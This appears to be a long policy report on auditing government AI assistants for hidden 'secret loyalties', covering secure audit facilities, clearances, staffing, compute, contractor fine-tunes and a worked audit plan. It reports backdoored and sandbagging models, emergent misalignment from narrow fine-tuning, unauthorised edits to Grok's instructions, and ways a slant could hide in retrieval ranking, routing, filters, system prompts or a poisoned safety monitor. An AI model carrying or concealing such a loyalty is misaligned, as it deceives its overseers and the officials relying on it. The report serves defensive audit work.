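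A model's full reasoning and training data are also valuable to competitors. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. A rival could use that text to train its own model. Logs may also contain customers' private conversations, which the developer has promised not to share.

The June order allows for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone on the testing team leaks or steals the model), but it leaves the details for later negotiation, so Ropes & Gray advised developers to study the terms before joining. The firm also raises the concern that a developer outside the United States might alarm its own government by giving an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

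An executive who had planted a loyalty could give the same reasons for refusing access. An auditor can't easily tell honest caution from concealment, so it makes sense to look for inspection methods that protect the developer's secrets but don't require trusting the developer.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues suggested that developers could give auditors more access without handing over a model's weights. Auditors could examine the model's internal activity through a special interface or work on the company's premises. An interface would suit fine-tuning and studies of internal activity, but auditors could not use it to confirm that they were testing the same model that customers use, and the developer could still see the tests.

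A secure room at the developer's site would deal with more of the problem. American courts use a version of this in patent disputes, where one company's experts may have to read the other's source code on a computer with no internet connection, with limits on what they can print. An AI auditor would need far more computing power to run thousands of tests. The developer could limit how much data leaves the room. For example, 100 megabytes of results would be one twenty-thousandth the size of the two-terabyte model. Auditors could also read suspicious training examples in the room and take out only their notes.

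Britain has tried something similar with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010, engineers with British security clearances examined Huawei's products at a secure centre in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the engineers, while a board led by British cybersecurity officials later oversaw the work. Despite the centre's apparent lack of independence, the board published serious criticisms in 2018 and 2019 and said it could give only limited assurance about the products. One difficulty was confirming that the equipment ran the same code the engineers had read.

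An AI auditor would also have difficulty confirming that the model it tested is the one in use. A hash would solve much of this problem if the agency ran the model on its own servers. If the developer ran the model, the auditor would also need a way to check what was on the developer's servers. The Banbury centre worked partly because Huawei wanted to sell to British phone companies. A large government customer has similar bargaining power before it signs a contract, but less once thousands of officials depend on the model.

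The room's equipment would need protection from both the developer and the government. If the developer owned the computers, it could record the auditor's prompts, and if the government owned them, the developer would worry that it might copy the model. The two sides could seal a machine together and agree to erase it afterwards. Some processors also keep data encrypted while they work on it, which in principle prevents the machine's owner from seeing the weights or the tests. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, particularly when they had physical access to the hardware, so neither side should rely on encryption alone.

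The model could instead go to a secure site that neither the developer nor the deciding agency runs, such as one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes using as outside assessors. The federation accepts that this step would take time and money. A centre that kept the weights for several months could run a far more thorough loyalty audit than the June order's 30 days allow, but the developer would have to trust its security throughout.

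## Clearances, staff and secure computers

A research centre that held a developer's weights for several months would still need staff who are legally allowed to see how the government uses the model. If the model acts on a secret loyalty only on a classified network, an auditor who has never seen that network can't recreate the conditions that trigger it. The developer's engineers know how they trained the memo assistant, but without clearances they can't look at the secret memo that went wrong.

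### Clearances on both sides

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one way to bring the two sides together. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the company's models on classified systems, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. They could probably explain an odd summary faster than any official, but they work for the company an auditor might suspect. OpenAI also runs the safety software around the model and has ruled out supplying versions without guardrails, so a tester under this agreement couldn't get a model with reduced safeguards. The agreement doesn't cover the NSA, which would need a separate one.

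To read a classified file, an auditor needs both a high enough clearance and a "need to know". Much intelligence material also requires a further approval, known as access to sensitive compartmented information. The agency that uses the assistant would therefore have to admit the auditor to each programme concerned, and its officials could refuse.

Much of an audit needs no clearance. Uncleared specialists can scan the weights, train test models and write paired memos about invented suppliers. A smaller cleared group can then run the same tests with real names on the secret network. This arrangement fails when the cleared group finds something strange, because they can't show it to the uncleared specialist who might understand it. They would have to rebuild the case with invented material, and a model that acts on a hidden loyalty only when handling real secrets might behave normally in the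 rebuilt version.

### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates most applicants, and officials then decide each case (adjudication). ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that a contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Other published figures are much lower, mainly because they measure something different. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives only the investigation time and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. Jones found in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council had published two different averages for Secret clearances in the same quarter.

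| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors' staff, whole process, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole government, whole process | 92 or 104 days | 205 days |
| DCSA investigation only, fastest 90% of cases | 40 days | 60 days |

Vetting at intelligence agencies takes longer still. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, it lasts nine to twelve months on average and can include a polygraph test, and an existing clearance may not speed it up.

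AI researchers with foreign relatives, colleagues and former employers are probably more likely than most applicants to be in the slowest tenth of clearance investigations, because investigators have more to check. Contractors' Top Secret investigations average 97 days overall, but 60 days for the fastest 90%. If both figures described the same applicants, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days, since 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 430 = 97. The two groups differ somewhat, so this is a rough estimate.

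According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a GAO review in December 2025 found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, so all these numbers should be treated with some caution.

DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who wants AI to make very small decisions and pass them up to a human. But investigation is no longer the longest stage. Even if DCSA could investigate a contractor's employee instantly, the average Top Secret applicant would still wait 146 days for the paperwork and the decision.

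The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting start work before it ends, on the strength of a preliminary check. A loyalty auditor could therefore spend several useful months on the unclassified part of the job. Interim clearances can give earlier access to secrets, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) cites experts who said that some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use. In any case, the June order gives the government up to 30 days with an unreleased model, so it has to clear its auditors long before the model arrives.

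### Why AI researchers are hard to clear

Only citizens can hold a US security clearance, which rules out many of the best candidates, although agencies can sometimes give non-citizens limited access. Most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, but the Institute for Law & AI reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies are still foreign nationals. The engineer who knows most about a model's training may therefore be someone the government can't brief.

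Restrictions on foreign nationals can also disrupt unclassified work. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that the government let it restore Mythos to selected organisations about two weeks later. An audit team that relied on uncleared foreign specialists could suddenly lose them under a similar order.

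Past drug use is another obstacle, particularly for people from Silicon Valley. Some agencies tolerate almost none, while others overlook use from several years ago. A researcher who doesn't know which standard they will face has little reason to apply if they can start at a company next month.

### The skills a loyalty audit needs

Companies and government each have about half of the necessary skills:

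| Skill | Use in a loyalty audit | Where most of the experts work |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity | Finding out whether a supplier's name influences a memo | AI companies, universities, a few non-profits |
| Training test models | Planting known loyalties to measure how often auditors find them | AI companies, AISI, non-profits such as FAR.AI |
| Automated red-teaming | Running and sorting thousands of staged conversations | AI companies, AISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre |
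| Statistics and test design | Telling a real slant from chance | NIST, defence test offices, national laboratories |
| Counter-intelligence | Choosing likely principals and working out how they might recruit an insider | FBI, CIA, NSA |

The leading AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety, security and alignment (making models do what people intend). The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had just over 20 staff in late 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI lists backdoors among the subjects they worked on. The NSA keeps its staffing secret, so it may have more of the necessary people than outsiders know.

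People who know both AI and a second field are the scarcest. Officials told the institute that cyber agencies lack staff who can manage projects involving both AI and hacking, and people who understand both interpretability and foreign recruitment of insiders must be even rarer. A team can combine these skills, but its members need time to learn each other's vocabulary, so they should work on practice models together before a real audit. These specialists are also hard to find because the government has no full list of its cleared AI security specialists, and agencies often don't know what skills other agencies have.

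### Pay and recent hiring

The top base rate on the ordinary federal pay scale was about $163,000 in 2025, and an agency can't pay more than that to someone it hires as a temporary expert or consultant. The best-paid researchers at AI companies earn seven or eight figures a year. A researcher paid $10 million a year would cost as much as the Commerce Department's whole testing centre. A loyalty audit doesn't need many people at that level, but the government also pays ordinary specialists much less than companies do, and the gap grows with seniority.

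Memorandum 11 tells agencies to use special pay and hiring powers for AI specialists, but politics can still interfere with hiring. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director of its testing centre, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Burns was known for research on inferring what a language model treats as true from its internal activity, which is close to what a loyalty auditor does.

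The main recruitment drive is Tech Force, which the government's personnel office launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. It aimed for 1,000 people in its first group, but by May 2026 it had hired about 200, of whom only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and 500 in November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding, and another official blamed federal hiring's preference for veterans.

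Two years is a short term for work that needs a clearance, because a recruit who waited 243 days for a Top Secret clearance would spend a third of the term without it. A bill introduced in the House in November would give such recruits a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The Pentagon also has its own branch of the programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

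Tech Force could supply engineers to build and maintain test software. It is less likely to supply people who can judge whether a strange pattern inside a model is evidence of a hidden loyalty, because few people have the necessary research experience at the start of their careers. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the June order also directed the programme towards cybersecurity.

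### Running a frontier model on a classified computer

The US government already has computers big enough for a loyalty audit. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer at the lab in New Mexico that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Venado has roughly 2,500 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each with about 96 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, so it would need at least 21 of these chips just to hold its weights.

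If the model handled 100,000 tokens in each of the 20,000 automated audits described earlier, and used every weight for every token, it would need about two operations per weight for each token, or 4 × 10^21 in all. A chip of this kind can do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so all of Venado could finish in little more than an hour. Models write text much less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed, the job would take about half a day.

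White-box work needs more memory and storage. Retraining every weight, for example to plant a practice loyalty in a copy of the model, commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or around 170 chips for the whole model. Recording internal activity also takes a lot of storage. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a full record of one audit would fill 200 gigabytes, and a record of all 20,000 would fill four million gigabytes. Auditors would have to choose a few layers and a few moments in each memo to record.

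Secrecy would probably cause more trouble than the need for computing power. A classified network has no ordinary internet connection, so security staff must check every tool before it goes in and every result before it comes out. An automated auditor such as Petri also runs on an AI model, so the facility would need a second model on the same network. This would preferably come from a different developer, to avoid having a model with a hidden loyalty help audit itself.

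Memorandum 11 ordered a plan, due in early September 2026, for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The White House wanted the plan to include high-security computing facilities and a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. A test range could hold realistic copies of secret networks, which would let auditors simulate the conditions that might trigger a hidden loyalty, without disturbing real work.

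### The Energy Department's laboratories

Venado's owners could supply people as well as machines. The Energy Department oversees 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons and share Venado. Their staff routinely work with nuclear secrets. About 15,000 scientists work across the national laboratories, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. Most don't study AI, but many can design an experiment and analyse messy data.

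Some of the national laboratories have more relevant experience. Sandia helped to test the TrojAI detectors, and Los Alamos worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing the o1 model's reasoning. Horizon thinks the laboratories could plausibly host classified evaluations if the Commerce Department's centre takes a smaller role. One official told the Institute for Law & AI that the laboratories were less short of AI staff than other agencies, but also had trouble recruiting.

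The laboratories would need the developer's permission to do more than use the model, even on their own supercomputer. They also have an interest in the result, because their scientists use OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes and would lose a valued tool if an audit went badly. The Energy Department also grants its own clearances, which don't automatically give a Los Alamos physicist access to a Pentagon programme.

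### Outside auditors with clearances

Since no agency has all the necessary people, the government could give outsiders security clearances and call on them when needed. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND already have many cleared staff. Universities and non-profits have some of the missing AI skills, and an agency can borrow their employees under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The home institution continues to pay part or all of the salary. Arranging this usually takes three to six months. The act doesn't cover employees of for-profit companies, so agencies can't use it to borrow staff from the AI developers.

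Agencies can also hire contractors. If they agree general terms in advance, they can order specific work within weeks, whereas choosing a new supplier can take up to two years. Memorandum 11 also directs the personnel office to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea untested and predicts problems with clearances, intellectual property and pay. A reserve suits emergencies better than routine checks, because if the memo assistant changes every few weeks, its auditors need to be available that often.

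Federal rules reserve the final decision for government officials. They also require closer supervision when one contractor evaluates another, as an outside auditor of the memo assistant would. The agency must have enough expertise of its own to question the contractor's work. Without AI specialists, it might be unable to tell whether an audit was any good.

AI researchers often own shares or options in their employers, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. The government can relax its conflict-of-interest rules for short appointments, but an auditor who held a developer's shares would lose money by exposing a loyalty in its model. The Anthropic engineers at the NSA have a different conflict. Ferreira reports that they help to customise Mythos there, so they would be checking their own work.

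Clearance investigators look for disloyalty to the United States, ties to other countries and risks of blackmail, so an engineer who would do anything for an American chief executive might pass easily. An agency would have to ask separately about shareholdings, past employers and promises of future jobs. Vetting also doesn't stop every leak. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance and worked for Booz Allen when he took the NSA's files, and a cleared auditor could copy a model's weights in the same way.

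The government can also withdraw a clearance. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the cybersecurity agency CISA who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. He also ordered clearances suspended for people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An outside auditor whose income depends on classified work would have to weigh the risk of losing clearance before reporting that a model favours someone close to the president. Secrecy agreements would make it hard for the auditor to warn the public instead.

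## Checking contractors' fine-tunes and the software around the model

Even an auditor with every clearance could test the wrong thing, because agencies rarely run a model exactly as a testing centre examined it. Fine-tuning or software that other companies add could bias the memo assistant towards a supplier, even if the developer's model has no such bias.

The underlying model can also change while the product keeps its name. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and other data for military commanders and helps them choose targets faster. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven to analyse intelligence.

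Vincent reports that Maven's users moved to ChatGPT and Grok after the department fell out with Anthropic. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Even if Maven performed as well as before, a loyalty audit of Claude would not have covered the models that replaced it.

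### The layers of a government assistant

The memo assistant might have seven layers, each with its own records and its own test:

| Layer | Who controls it | What an auditor would ask to see | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | Exact version, earlier audit results | Paired memos on the developer's plain model |
| Government fine-tune | Developer, or a contractor with its permission | Training examples, copies saved during training | The same memos before and after the extra training |
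| Standing instructions | Developer, integrator, sometimes the office itself | Full text, every edit and who approved it | Remove the instructions and rerun the memos |
| Document retrieval | Integrator, and anyone who can add documents | List of documents, ranking settings, passages retrieved | Plant matching reports about two suppliers and compare their ranks |
| Routing between models | Whoever runs the platform, or the user | Record of which model answered each prompt | Send the same task to every model |
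| Filters | Developer and integrator | Rules and blocked messages | Pass the same sentences through with the names swapped |
| Tools | Integrator and agency | Tool descriptions, permissions, record of actions | Give the agent simulated tools and compare what it does |

A loyalty in the base model can reach every product built on it, while one in a fine-tune affects fewer users but may be harder for outsiders to examine. Claude Gov models, for example, refuse less often when they handle classified material, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Whoever chooses the training examples for such a version could include hundreds of memos that treat one supplier leniently. Harper reports that the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. That training has to happen in secure facilities, so a tester without clearance might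 never see the result.

A sentence in the standing instructions (the system prompt) such as "treat anonymous complaints about established suppliers with caution" would look like good practice and help the same companies in every memo. A colleague might also have written it. ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, lets staff use custom GPTs, versions with saved instructions and files. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists "reusable playbooks" among the features of Grok for Government. An auditor therefore needs the complete text that reaches the model after the software has combined everyone's instructions.

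Document retrieval software can hide a report even when the model works correctly. The software splits the agency's documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, then gives the model only the closest matches, perhaps ten. If somebody adjusts the ranking so that an incriminating passage falls from eighth place to twelfth, the model writes an accurate summary of the passages it receives, which no longer include that one. A scan of the model's weights would not detect this, but the auditor can test the ranking without using the model.

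Contractors may also add their own reference material to the system. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's account of draft contract terms, explains that this material can shape answers through retrieval and that the contractor would still own it. A contractor that also sells equipment to the agency might include flattering descriptions of its own products.

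Routing software chooses which model answers a question. Grok for Government has "auto, fast and expert" modes, and staff also choose between different companies' models. One official told Tucker that Gemini suited searches and ChatGPT suited text, so a single memo could involve two companies' models. Someone who controlled automatic routing could send every question about one supplier to a weaker model that misses problems. The pattern would show only in the routing records, because each model would pass a test for favouritism.

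Filters can remove text before the model reads it or before the user does. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes safeguards in both the model and the surrounding platform. A filter meant to block unproven allegations could apply a stricter standard to text that names one company, and an official would receive the memo without the sentence it removed.

An agent with tools can favour someone through its actions, such as asking one supplier for a quote before the others. A preference can also be hidden in the descriptions the model uses to decide when to call each tool. One of them might direct every question about prices to a particular supplier's catalogue. Formatting can matter too. In AISI's contest, the indentation of a tool list switched Oak's underperformance on and off. In September an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil staff couldn't build agents or use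 the models inside their inboxes. But the department had been training sailors to build agents since at least July, so the software around the model is likely to grow.

### The edit to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, a popular AI model, altered its political output within hours. On the social network X, it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

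xAI explained the next day that somebody had edited the prompt without permission at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout 'White Genocide'* reports. The company had a review process for such changes, but the editor got round it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks. It did not say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out.

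The edit didn't change the weights, so a hash of the model would have matched the approved version, and a scan for backdoors would have found nothing new. Users noticed the problem quickly only because the edit was so crude.

An edit from February 2025 was closer to a secret loyalty. It added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and users learned of the instruction from the reasoning Grok displayed. xAI called both edits unauthorised, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and published Grok's prompts online after the May incident.

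Publishing the instructions lets anyone look for a suspicious one, but readers can't confirm that the live system uses the published text, and the government version may have different instructions. An agency could ask the integrator for a hash of the approved instructions, have the software check the instructions against it before each session, and rerun a set of paired memos after every edit. These checks would have caught the May edit before most staff started work, if the person who made it could not also change the hash.

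### How a narrow fine-tune can change a model broadly

Extra training can also change a model in ways that nobody intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, although the code was the same. An auditor who reads a contractor's training data therefore has to consider the requests as well as the answers.

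Later experiments found similar effects with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that researchers trained on risky financial data. Its share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that the original model already had. After a narrow fine-tune, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the pattern throughout training, they found no misaligned answers. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers without fine-tuning. A contractor with access to the weights could also try suppressing the pattern during training, although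 the experiment did not test whether this works against hidden loyalties.

The problem may be less common than these results suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping the training early could prevent the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of task performance. However, the misalignment was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion weights, and the most capable models an agency might buy are probably at least that large.

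Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. It also warns that some fixes hide the problem, so that models pass standard tests but still misbehave in certain contexts. A contractor that cleaned up a faulty fine-tune in this way could accidentally give the model an activation condition.

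None of these experiments gave a model a principal, so the general hostility they produced wasn't a hidden loyalty. But they show that testing a model only on the contractor's own task can miss a large change in its behavior elsewhere. For example, if an integrator trained the memo assistant on one supplier's past proposals, the assistant might start to favor that supplier in intelligence summaries too. The agency would want to know about that preference even if nobody had planted it.

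### Comparing the delivered system with the developer's model

An auditor can look for changes of this kind by giving the same work to the developer's plain model and to the system the contractor delivered. Suppose each one summarises 100 reports with bad news about supplier A, and the same 100 reports with supplier B's name instead. These invented results show how the comparison works:

| | Warnings about A left out | Warnings about B left out | Difference |
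|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Delivered system | 19 | 6 | 13 |

The added layers account for 12 of the 13 extra omissions, if the auditor has run enough memos to rule out chance. The subtraction also allows for legitimate changes in a government version, which may refuse less often or write in a different style, because those changes should affect both suppliers equally. The comparison cannot reveal a loyalty that was already in the developer's model, because the same slant would appear in both rows. The auditor needs a model from another company to detect that.

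When a loyalty depends on two layers, removing layers from the delivered system one at a time is a better way to find the source than adding each one alone to the plain model. For example, a backdoor in the fine-tune might be triggered by a phrase in the standing instructions. Neither layer would have any effect alone, so adding them separately would miss the loyalty, but the slant would disappear when either was removed.

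Removing one layer at a time fails in the opposite case, where two layers can each cause a problem on their own. If retrieval buries bad reports and the instructions also soften them, removing either layer leaves the other's effect in place. The auditor should therefore test each layer alone and also remove each one from the full system. With six layers on top of the base model, this takes 14 versions, including the plain model and the full system, while testing every combination would take 64. The smaller set can still miss a problem that depends on a complicated combination of three or more layers, but it gives a good idea of where to look next.

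The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity if the developer grants access. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before a narrow fine-tune could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If the same approach worked for favouritism, auditors could use it to decide which kinds of memo to test first.

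Most of the difficulties are practical. The integrator has to agree to switch layers off, and the developer has to keep the right version of its model available. On GenAI.mil, the official who spoke to Vincent said there was no API access, so staff couldn't connect their own software to the models. An auditor without special access would have to type in hundreds of memos by hand.

Fine-tunes and the software around the model can also change after an audit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring systems in use because they assume nobody can be certain a model is free of hidden loyalties. A monitor that reads finished memos would cover the model, the fine-tune and the software at once, but it would have to compare many memos to detect a slant.

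### Who has the right to run the comparison

The standard federal contract for commercial products lets the government inspect or test what a contractor delivers for acceptance. An agency can use this right to run paired memos on the finished assistant, and it can usually buy access to the developer's ordinary model for comparison. It doesn't automatically get the contractor's instructions or ranking settings, or versions of the assistant with layers switched off. Access to these depends on each contract, and the Pentagon has published little about its own contracts.

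GSA, the federal purchasing agency, proposed much stronger rights in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause, would have let the government run automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Several of its terms would have suited a loyalty audit:

- The contractor had to provide a way to run the tests automatically, and the government could keep its questions secret.
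- The system had to record which model handled a request and why, and which sources it retrieved.
- The contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one.
- On request, the contractor had to hand over existing documents on known biases, including those that came from commercial, political or personal interests.

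GSA rewrote the clause in June after industry objected. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the new draft would bind companies throughout the supply chain, even those with no direct government contract. The draft distinguishes between the company that trains a model, the one that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the company that delivers the finished product. Crowell & Moring explain that the integrator's role covers system prompts, retrieval sources and guardrails, so an auditor would know to ask the integrator about them.

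But the June draft also says that contractors don't have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, and an integrator could argue that its system prompt is a trade secret. The draft exempts models built into common commercial products such as word processors, so it might not cover a memo assistant that officials open from a menu in their writing software. GSA asked whether the clause deals adequately with foreign owners who could covertly change a model's outputs, but didn't ask the same about American owners.

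Neither draft gives an agency any rights yet. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on the June version until 3 August, before any formal rule. There is no public sign that GSA has made that version final. GSA also wrote the clause for its own contracts, so the Pentagon would probably have to negotiate similar terms for Maven.

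No public body is responsible for routinely checking these layers for favouritism. The Commerce Department's testing centre mostly tests developers' models before agencies or contractors add anything, although its agreement with GSA could bring it closer to finished systems. The products on GenAI.mil have Impact Level 5 approval, which covers only data security. An agency that wants the comparison has to arrange it, and the people who know the system best often work for the integrator.

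Maven may get closer scrutiny than most assistants. Its contract ceiling exceeds $1 billion, and Harper reports that the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a programme of record, with an established place in the defence budget, by the end of September. That status usually brings a formal test plan, which could include a comparison with the developers' own models. The plan would have to require a new comparison whenever Palantir changed the model or the software around it.

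## Planning and running the tests: a worked audit

A comparison between the developer's model and the contractor's system is only as good as the memos used in it. Somebody has to decide whose names to put in the memos, how many to run and how much to trust a clean result, and agencies have no official template for these decisions. CAISI is taking comments until 22 February on a draft about "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). There is no public sign of a similar draft on secret loyalties.

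Suppose an agency gives a team of auditors three months with the memo assistant. They could work in this order, with a common mistake to avoid at each step:

| Step | Common mistake | How the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| List the principals | Naming only foreign states | The list has no domestic company, official or integrator |
| Write scenarios in which each would gain | Leaving the principal nothing to gain | Practice models with planted loyalties pass as easily as honest ones |
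| Run each scenario with the names swapped | Swapping in only one other name | The gap shrinks or reverses with a third name |
| Grade the memos | Letting the AI grader see the names | Grades change when someone hides the names |
| Examine internals and training data | Mistaking knowledge of a company for loyalty to it | The same signal appears for companies nobody suspects |
| Have a second team repeat the work | Handing over the first team's scenarios | Both teams accuse the same honest practice models |
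| Write the finding | Reporting a pass without its limits | The report gives no number of tests and no detection rate |

### Choosing the principals and the scenarios

The auditors could start from the roughly 25 high-priority principals in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, then rank them by their ability to reach the model. Banerjee and Aarne compare possible attackers by motive, skill and access. A state can recruit an insider, break into a network or corrupt a supplier, and an insider already has access to the training systems. Terrorists are mostly limited to planting text in public data, so they can rank near the bottom. The auditors should add anyone who would gain from this agency's memos in particular, such as its largest suppliers and the integrator. Suppose they end up with 12 names.

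For each principal, the auditors then need scenarios in which honest work would harm that principal's interests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends this approach, with matched controls. To test for loyalty to a foreign minister, for example, the auditors could give the assistant forty reports, three of which show the minister's family moving money abroad, before a decision on sanctions. A memo about office furniture would be a worse test because it gives a model loyal to the minister no reason to act. The agency's analysts should check that the files look like their real work.

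Choosing the comparison names is difficult. If the auditors invent a supplier, the model may detect that the memo is a test. If they use a real one, the model's training data may include a past fraud conviction, which would be a reasonable basis for treating that supplier more harshly. The best compromise is probably to use several real suppliers of similar size and record, and to run the same memos through other companies' models. Models without hidden loyalties should have learned most of the same public information about a supplier, so a gap in treatment that appears in only one model is more suspicious.

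### The swapped-principal control

Lamerton and Roger tried this kind of swap on their 7-billion-weight model. They collected 50 answers to prompts that named the true principal, and did the same for each of four other politicians. The loyalty showed in 18% of the answers about the true principal and in 4% to 8% of the answers about each of the others.

The gap is in the direction a hidden loyalty would produce, but 50 answers is a small sample. The true rate for the principal could be between about 10% and 31%, and the rates for the other four could be as high as 14% to 19%, so the ranges overlap. Pooling the answers about the other four politicians makes the result more convincing. If the answers are independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance at most about three times in a hundred.

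The test was also about as easy as possible, because the auditors already knew both the principal and the activation condition. Given the same information, the automated auditor Petri scored the true principal higher on three of its four measures. When Petri was given only the principal, swapping the names revealed nothing useful, because the loyalty rarely activated. The control is therefore good for confirming a suspicion, but only when the scenarios trigger the behaviour.

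Another of Lamerton and Roger's models shows why one comparison name is not enough. They trained it on examples of the loyal behaviour but none of when to hold back, and its loyalty spread to politicians who resembled the principal. It encouraged extreme action in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who compared the principal only with the first politician might have seen almost no difference.

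In practice, an AI model will then have to grade the thousands of memos. The auditors should choose a grader from a different developer and hide the suppliers' names from it, in case it is biased towards some of them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety monitor.

People should also check a sample of the grades, because even a small error rate matters when slanted memos are rare. Suppose the checks show that the grader flags 2% of fair memos and catches 80% of slanted ones. If it flags 3% of the assistant's memos, the true share *x* of slanted memos satisfies

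0.03 = 0.8*x* + 0.02(1 − *x*),

which gives about 1.3%. Roughly two-thirds of the flags would be mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a more careful version of this correction, which also allows for the small number of grades that people have checked.

### How many tests are enough

Some loyal behaviour is so blatant that seeing it once is enough, as when a model encourages sabotage. If each prompt has a chance *p* of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent prompts is one minus the chance of missing it every time:

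1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

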